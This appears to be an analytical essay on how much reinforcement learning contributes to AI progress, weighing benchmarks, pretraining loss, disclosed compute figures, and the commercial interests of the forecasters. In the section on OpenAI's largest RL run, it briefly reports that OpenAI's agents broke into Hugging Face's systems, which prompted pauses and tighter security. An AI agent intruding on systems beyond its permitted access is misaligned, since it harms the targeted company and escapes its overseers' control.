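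Better models may not explain all of that. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. This could bias the trend in either direction, since researchers may give agents easier tasks as they learn what agents are good at, or harder ones as they come to trust them.

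Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. iXBT reports a 29% success rate for building training and evaluation environments. That figure matters for RL in particular, because a shortage of good environments could hold it back.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate progress. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. In November 2026 he put it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. His September analysis of OpenAI's earlier data found about 15 minutes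 over the first seven months of the year, with little change by July.

Part of the gap comes from the comparison he chose. The benchmark side of it was extrapolated to newer models rather than measured. METR's own 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was three or four hours, 11 to 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. METR expected a gap of up to ten times, because a specialist often finishes a task much faster than the general programmers who set its benchmark times.

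The lack of growth also depends on the 80% threshold. In October, agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, whereas in March they had completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours. The length of task that they complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. A company that needs reliable work will care more about Naam's measure, by which agents have hardly improved. But agents are clearly getting better at long tasks, even if they still fail at most of them.

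Naam's evidence counts most against the claim that RL's gains carry over to tasks outside training. If scores on checkable tasks rise steadily while reliability on everyday research barely improves, some of the benchmark gains are limited to tasks close to those developers trained for. It is weaker evidence about the cost of RL or the slope of its scaling curve, because OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of RL from everything else that changed.

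### Better base models

Even a steady rise in scores doesn't show that RL caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began using more RL, spending more inference compute and having models write out their reasoning within the same few months of 2024. Developers have also replaced the base models since then.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how much the company's base models had improved. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

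Most of the recent improvement came suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to AI doing some of the research.

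In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes use of the fact that RL doesn't affect this measure. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared log-perplexity with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

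| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, although the base model's predictions barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed a similar pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal pretraining results.

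This is the best public evidence that training after the base model drove the gains of 2024 and early 2025. It doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, and GPT-4o doesn't. Two base models with the same log-perplexity can also differ in other ways, since OpenAI measures it only on its own code.

After February 2026, the comparison no longer helps, because pretraining and RL were both changing. A rough calculation shows how little the public figures settle. Between o1 and o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute came with 6.5 points on Anthropic's index. Suppose that every tenfold increase is worth the same, and that the index has roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's. In the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose 16 points:

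- If RL compute grew fourfold a year, it went through about 0.65 of a tenfold increase, which is worth 4 points.
- If it grew tenfold every four months, it went through about 3.2 tenfold increases, worth 21 points.

RL could therefore account for a quarter of the rise or for all of it, depending on a growth rate that OpenAI hasn't published.

Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol an ECI of 162, 12 points more than GPT-5, and pretraining could also account for all of that gain, without any RL scaling. GPT-4.5's log-perplexity was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its ECI was 10 points higher. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, indicates that GPT-5.6 Sol's base model has a log-perplexity of about 0.82. That is roughly 0.08 lower than OpenAI's base models up to GPT-5.2, which would be worth 29 points at the rate seen between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The actual gain was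 less than half that, so the rate clearly isn't constant.

Ord suspects that the sudden fall in log-perplexity is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. If Ord is right, RL and inference contributed more to the progress in 2026 than the curve suggests, which would weaken his own case about RL.

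### Longer reasoning, better tools and AI-assisted research

Tools alone can change a score substantially. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results, released on the same day, differ by 37 points, although only the harness changed. OpenAI also updated the software Astra uses to operate a computer, and reports that the model and software together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure doesn't separate the model's contribution from the software's.

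Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside software. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed recent RL at these conditions. If so, RL caused some of the acceleration on the other measures, but its benefits didn't carry over to WeirdML. One measure is too little to settle the point, and allowing only five attempts also limits how much inference compute can help.

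Whether longer reasoning explains the recent gains is still in dispute. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the view in its title. A commenter suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete, which would mean that each hour of work is getting more expensive. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI says the new models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. That counts against longer answers as the explanation for this release's gains, but the improvement could come from the better base model as much as from additional RL.

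Synthetic reasoning data also makes it harder to measure how much RL contributes. When a developer trains a model on another model's worked solutions before RL, as Microsoft did with Phi-4-reasoning, an analyst who compares the model before and after its own RL will credit the gains from those solutions to the base model.

AI tools may also be speeding up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, a figure that Infobae's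 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration on top of the first, the overall frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. Each company may simply have had one speedup when it adopted RL on a large scale, with Anthropic a year later.

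METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can shift chips from pretraining to RL without its total compute growing any faster. But the timing is the only evidence for it, and Anthropic hasn't published how much compute it uses for RL.

### OpenAI's largest RL run

OpenAI's statements on RL compute are mostly about pauses. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI then temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments, and RL compute fell sharply. It also stopped RL for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI adds that it held back its largest planned frontier RL run until August 28.

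That run shows that OpenAI still thinks RL is worth more compute, almost a year after Ord wrote that cheap scaling was ending. OpenAI hasn't said how much larger the run is than earlier ones, what it costs or how much it improved the model. Astra began reaching customers on September 3, six days after OpenAI lifted the hold, so later models probably got most of any benefit from the run.

The September report also shows why a company's total RL compute is a poor guide to how much went into any one model. After OpenAI tightened security on August 7, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their GPUs in the RL work that OpenAI analyzed. Within a week, other models gained 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the GPUs, while the rest went to other models and experiments.

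### A test that would isolate RL

To measure what RL contributes, a laboratory would start from a single base model, including any training on synthetic solutions, and make several copies. It would train them with, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of RL compute, using the same method and the same pool of tasks. It would then test every copy with the same tools and the same limits on answer length. In this invented example, two copies each take a test at two limits:

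| RL compute | Score at 10,000 tokens | Score at 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40% | 52% |
| 10 units | 47% | 60% |

RL adds 7 or 8 points at a fixed reasoning length (down a column), and longer reasoning adds 12 or 13 points (across a row). A developer that releases only its best result each time would report a rise from 40% to 60%, and an outsider might credit all 20 points to RL.

The laboratory needs to test at least three amounts of RL, preferably spanning a factor of a thousand or more, because two can't show whether the gains are shrinking. Some test tasks should be of a kind the model never practiced, to measure how well the gains carry over. The laboratory should also repeat the experiment with a stronger base model, because published studies on smaller models suggest that the gain from RL depends on the model it starts from.

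Keeping the method fixed may be unfair to developers, who would improve it as they scale up. They could run a second series using the best method available for each amount of compute. Comparing the two series would show how much of the progress comes from better methods and how much from compute alone.

The largest runs would be expensive, but a company already trains many versions of a model while preparing a release. It could save copies of the model at several points during a long RL run and test them all at fixed answer lengths. These copies are not quite as good as separate runs, because a developer normally tunes a run for its planned length, but outsiders would still learn much more from the results than from a launch chart.

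### Verdicts on the forecasts

| Forecast | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: rapid gains while RL is cheap | Borne out | Scores rose fast in 2024 and 2025 on nearly unchanged base models |
| Epoch AI: growth of RL compute slows, perhaps in 2026 | Undecidable | The leading laboratories don't publish RL compute |
| Epoch AI: progress may slow as a result | Contradicted up to September 2026 | The ECI kept rising at about 15 points a year |
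| Ord: one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 | Undecidable | Reasoning improved, but base models did too |
| Ord: cheap RL scaling then ends | Undecidable | OpenAI hasn't disclosed the price or results of its largest run |

Amodei's forecast was also the easiest to get right. When he made it, OpenAI had already released o1 and announced o3, so he was predicting that a visible trend would continue for a while.

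Epoch AI said only that progress might slow, and it allowed that better data and algorithms could keep it fast, so the absence of a slowdown is weak evidence against its reasoning about compute. Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total training, and many used far less. The RL in those models therefore still used less compute than the largest training runs of early 2025. But because Anthropic's pretraining runs were also smaller, its RL may have caught up with them, and Epoch AI's argument would begin to apply to the company at that point.

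Whether Ord's forecast of jumps was right depends partly on the size of a jump. If a jump is the 6.5 points from o1 to o3, models have made about two and a half since GPT-5, slightly more than even his revised forecast allows. But he was forecasting the gains from RL, and OpenAI's base models also improved greatly over the same period.

The evidence is less favorable to the broader worry at the end of Ord's essay, that developers were losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence effectively. OpenAI's pretraining curve suggests that at least one company regained that ability, partly by investing in compute. If the curve is accurate, Ord was too pessimistic about AI progress as a whole, though he may still have been right about RL.

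### What the forecasters have said since

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord still forecasts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which can't be tested before 2027. But he doesn't treat slow progress as certain. He has since written about the conditions under which AI that helps with AI research could produce an intelligence explosion, a period of rapidly escalating capabilities that wouldn't depend on RL compute alone.

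A comment under the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that METR's horizons rose faster because RL compute was catching up with pretraining. Once it has caught up, growth would slow to the earlier trend, and the lasting effect would be that models reach each level of ability less than a year sooner. The steady ECI trend doesn't refute this, because improvements in pretraining may have taken over just as the effect of RL began to fade.

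Amodei, who had forecast fast progress, called in September 2026 for all frontier laboratories to slow down together. He did so because of the risks, not because he thought the returns to training were falling.

The people closest to the current models don't expect a slowdown. METR found no significant obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, although it says it isn't confident in that conclusion. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But he describes RL, along with prompting and finetuning, as a way to draw out capabilities that pretraining has already created, which is a smaller role than OpenAI gave RL when it launched o3. If advances in pretraining do make models improve faster in 2027, that will count against Ord's forecast of a slowdown, but it won't show that RL is still early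 in its scaling.

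## Weighing what each speaker stands to gain

Developers keep most of the figures that would settle this dispute private, so outsiders have to decide how far to believe people who have seen them. Many of those people own shares in the companies they describe. Dismissing an executive's claim for that reason, or trusting an academic because he has no model to sell, replaces evidence about RL with a guess about the speaker.

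### How much an interest should count

An interest changes how likely someone is to make a statement. How much a listener should learn from it depends on this comparison:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the statement if it is true) / (chance of the statement if it is false)

Take an invented executive who knows whether the gains from RL at her company are steady or shrinking. An outsider considers the two equally likely. Her interest makes her readier to report good news than bad:

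| What she says | Chance if gains are steady | Chance if gains are shrinking | Outsider's new estimate that gains are steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steady" | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Nothing | 8% | 20% | 29% |
| "Shrinking" | 2% | 20% | 9% |

The developer's report of steady gains raises the outsider's estimate that gains are steady only from 50% to 60%. If she would say this whatever the data showed, the estimate should stay at 50%. Her interest alone doesn't justify an estimate below 50%, because that would require her to make the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. The outsider learns far more if the developer admits that gains are shrinking, because she rarely does so without cause.

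A speaker's incentives matter most when listeners have to take a claim on trust. The credibility of a chart with labeled axes, or of a method that others can repeat, depends much less on who published it, although a company still chooses which charts to publish.

### What the developers had at stake

Anthropic was raising money when Amodei wrote that RL was early. Three weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in talks to raise funding at 60 billion value* (2025) reported that the company was close to raising $2 billion. On March 3, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, partly to buy more compute.

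OpenAI made its claims about RL at the o3 launch in April 2025, soon after a March funding round valued it at $300 billion. Weber and Renbarger (2025) note in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that much of this value depended on OpenAI converting from its nonprofit structure.

The sums involved were larger by February 2026, when Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that RL was scaling as pretraining had. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported the fundraising a month earlier. In December, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) had reported that the company had hired a law firm to prepare for a possible IPO, its first sale of shares to the public.

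Anthropic's business is unusually sensitive to what people believe about AI progress. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from companies that build its models into their products, so its success depends on how capable those models are. An investor who expected RL to stall would presumably have offered less in its funding rounds.

Computing contracts have since added to the pressure. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate, and the company must pay it however its business performs. It therefore badly needs models valuable enough to justify large amounts of compute. But it made these commitments after Amodei's January 2025 essay, so they can't explain what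 he wrote there.

Companies also want to attract researchers and to justify what they paid for them. In September 2025, Weber and Renbarger counted Meta among the leaders only if Mark Zuckerberg could get his expensive new hires to work together. Seven months later, Meta claimed smooth gains from RL while presenting the first model from the laboratory it had built around such hires.

Commercial interests can lead developers to understate the compute they use for RL as well as to overstate it. Alibaba disclosed the small number of questions used in one stage of RL on Qwen3, but not the number used in the next stage, which covered more than 20 subjects. Patel and AJ think the second number was much larger and that Alibaba withheld it to look efficient.

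### Amodei's essay as a test case

Amodei states in a footnote to his January 2025 essay that his main goal is to defend export controls, and he had argued for stronger ones a few weeks earlier. R1 seemed to undermine that argument, because if a Chinese company could match o1 cheaply, limiting China's supply of chips looked pointless.

He answered that RL was early, so rivals could catch up cheaply for a time. Once everyone spends hundreds of millions of dollars, he argued, only companies with enormous numbers of chips can compete, and export controls help decide which companies those are. He also had other arguments, such as that DeepSeek-V3's low cost fitted a normal trend of falling costs. But he needed the claim that RL was early to explain R1's sudden arrival.

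Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, though Amodei denies that the export controls he supports are a way to avoid competition. Jensen Huang, who publicly rebuked him over the controls, has a stake in them too, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips.

None of this settles whether RL really was early. To judge that, a reader can split the passage into separate claims and check each one:

| Claim | Support in January 2025 | What came out later |
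|---|---|---|
| All companies spend little on RL | Anthropic's own spending, which he did not disclose | True of DeepSeek, which reported $294,000 for R1; unknown for OpenAI |
| Spending more brings large gains | OpenAI's o1 charts and DeepSeek's training curve | o3 improved with ten times more RL |
| R1 was cheap to make from V3 | His own estimate ("probably very cheap") | Correct |
| Fewer companies will soon be able to keep up | No published evidence | Doubtful so far |

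The claim that RL was early in its scaling was well supported, at least for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek's later figures strengthened it. The claim was also somewhat awkward for Anthropic, which was in talks at a $60 billion valuation and had little to gain by announcing that a rival could turn a good base model into a top reasoning model for very little money.

The forecast that this opening would close rapidly was the reassuring part for investors and the part that the case for export controls needed most. It also had the least evidence behind it, and later events have supported it least. Yeni Şafak reports that by the time of Anthropic's IPO, freely downloadable models were only about four months behind closed ones by Epoch AI's estimate, and the Chinese company Moonshot was selling a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the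 differences between advanced models might narrow.

Amodei could still be right about the very best models. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch them. Other developers can also stay close by training on worked solutions from the leading models, so a narrow gap doesn't prove that compute no longer matters.

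A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* noticed that Amodei's essay never mentions R1-Zero and asked whether he was deliberately playing it down. Leaving it out made DeepSeek look less inventive, but it also left out some of the best public evidence for Amodei's own claim, because R1-Zero's scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps. The omission therefore doesn't establish his motive.

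A reader can also accept what Amodei said about RL and reject his policy. In the same week, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's success, arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. That argument doesn't depend on whether RL was still early in its scaling.

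### Private curves and withheld figures

Insiders can see training curves that their companies never publish, which gives them a great advantage over everyone else in this dispute. Josh You of Epoch AI gave this considerable weight when he judged that o3 was not the limit, and the models released since have proved him right.

The same people also withhold the figures others would need to check their claims. In his essay, Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train but declines to be more exact. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord had to guess how many tokens a typical RL attempt takes because the large laboratories don't usually publish that number.

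Secrecy is hard to interpret because companies have reason to hide good results as well as bad ones. A laboratory with an excellent RL recipe doesn't want rivals to learn how well it works. In the invented example, the executive's silence lowered the outsider's estimate to 29% because she was more likely to keep quiet when gains were shrinking. If she had been equally likely to keep quiet whether or not gains were shrinking, her silence wouldn't have changed the estimate.

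The timing of disclosures can be more revealing. Ord complained in October 2025 that laboratories had celebrated the gains from RL but "downplayed the ending of the remarkable era of pre-training scaling". OpenAI's log-perplexity figures later supported him, but OpenAI released them only in November 2026, after its newest base models had improved sharply. Whatever the reason for the delay, outsiders learned about the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 only when OpenAI also had better results to report. Published RL curves probably come disproportionately from good periods too.

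Legal duties can force companies to disclose some information. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports from a leaked prospectus that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity in 2025. But that figure covers both training models and running them for customers, so the cost of RL can't be worked out from it.

Outside evaluators could check a company's claims without publishing its methods. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators' main purpose is safety, but they could also confirm whether gains from RL were continuing. The value of this check to readers would depend largely on what the evaluators were free to report, and Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's October assessment is a discouraging sign.

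### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development, and Altman agreed. Anthropic had already filed draft papers for its IPO, so his call looks like a statement a self-interested executive would avoid.

Anthropic's founders stood to lose a lot of money if the IPO went badly. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that underwriters might lower the valuation or postpone the sale. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the IPO price. Every 1% off the valuation would have cost them about $1.5 billion in total. They sold only a small part of their stake, which WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts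 at more than 23 million shares, or about $1.9 billion.

It is much less clear that they paid this cost. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers still valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, three weeks after the call. The buyers lowered their estimates later that month, after a company briefing on its finances. In November the shares sold above the planned price range.

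Critics saw self-interest in Amodei's call to slow the AI race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. He concluded that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, an argument that doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

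The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new ones that can't afford to comply. It also alleged that METR has ties to Anthropic through one of its funders, while acknowledging that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. This allegation should be checked against funding records before anyone uses it to discount METR's findings, and even if true, it would not show that a particular measurement was wrong.

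Altman gave up less in the exchange than it seems. He said that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public", but OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. Hindustan Times took the remark as a dig at his rival. The Paypers reports that in October OpenAI was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

Actions are better evidence than agreement. OpenAI held back a new model in late September after it did badly in safety tests, giving up whatever the model would have earned. Anthropic's record is mixed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that it would let evaluators in but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, in a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next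 model by at least six weeks for security and alignment work. If so, Anthropic went further than Mowshowitz expected, but only the company can confirm the delay or its cost.

A company can protect itself by warning investors of disaster, so a long list of risks in a prospectus is not the same as a statement against interest. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an IPO expert who notes that companies commonly disclose many risks before selling shares. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that such disclosures limit a company's liability for fraud once regulators approve them.

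The calls are weak evidence in the dispute about RL. Amodei's stated reason was that capabilities were growing faster than developers' ability to control them. An executive who privately expected progress to stall would have less reason to say this. But a company whose spending was bringing smaller returns might also welcome an agreement that let everyone spend less. Albergotti (2026) makes the related point in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that an expensive race for the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch. The public record doesn't favor the commercial explanation over Amodei's own. It does show that he was willing to take some commercial risk for the sake of safety. That is a reason to take him seriously as a witness, but it doesn't measure what RL delivers.

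### The skeptics and commentators

Ord has no model to sell, but he has a professional stake because he has written a series of essays arguing that RL scales poorly, and his reputation could come to depend on that thesis. His work on AI governance doesn't give him a clear incentive either way. People who study the dangers of AI get more attention when progress is fast, but he forecasts that it will slow. A better reason to trust him than his incentives is that he published his readings of the charts, so others could find the weak steps, and he conceded some of their points.

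Epoch AI relies on grants and commissioned work, and OpenAI commissioned its FrontierMath problems. That gives Epoch AI a reason to stay on good terms with a company it assesses, which is relevant when it reports OpenAI's scores on those problems. The tie's influence is less apparent in Epoch AI's analysis of RL, because Epoch AI's Josh You reached a conclusion unfavorable to OpenAI, that the company was unlikely to be able to scale RL by many orders of magnitude.

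Martin Casado's firm invests in AI companies, so what he stands to gain depends on which ones it held when he spoke. A forecast that RL will disappoint could help an investment in a company using a different method and hurt one in a large lab, and a firm with many investments may hold both.

Founders of companies pursuing rival approaches have a more obvious interest. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less computing power than OpenAI, so it benefits if investors believe the field now needs new research more than greater scale. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has founded a company on the view that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence. But he already held this view while Meta was building language models, before he had a financial interest in it, and people often start companies because of what they already believe.

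Podcast hosts have sponsors to consider. Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei had sponsorship from Labelbox, which sells RL tasks and environments, and from Jane Street, a trading firm that had joined Anthropic's funding round in March 2025. Patel nevertheless pressed Amodei on the lack of a public scaling law for RL, and asked why laboratories were paying to teach models individual office programs. The second question went against Labelbox's interests, since its business depends on laboratories buying such tasks.

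### A procedure for judging a claim

1. Separate private knowledge from advocacy. Mark what the speaker could have seen directly, then what he inferred, and then what he wants someone to do about it. Amodei knew what Anthropic spent on RL. He was guessing about other companies, and the future of export controls was a matter of policy.

2. Prefer claims that can be proved wrong. DeepSeek could have contradicted Amodei's statement that R1 was very cheap by publishing a large bill. Nobody outside can contradict "the same scaling" until he says how many points each tenfold increase brings. Promises to slow down have a similar weakness. On the podcast ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, in which case nobody can tell whether a company has slowed.

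3. Look for statements against interest, using the speaker's interests on the day. Ask what the statement could have cost and whether the speaker paid it. Amodei's admission to Patel that extra compute eventually brings less than hiring engineers came during a funding round, and deserves more weight than his optimism in the same interview. (It may have cost him little, since investors also like to hear that a company will control its spending.) When people with opposed interests agree, as Amodei and Ord do that each further step in scaling costs much more than the last, the point needs less checking.

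4. Check the speaker's record on specific claims, including how he handled mistakes. In the same essay, Amodei corrected his own earlier statements about which chips DeepSeek owned. Ord softened his forecast within weeks of publishing it. A reader should give credit for corrections like these, but should also use the corrected version from then on.
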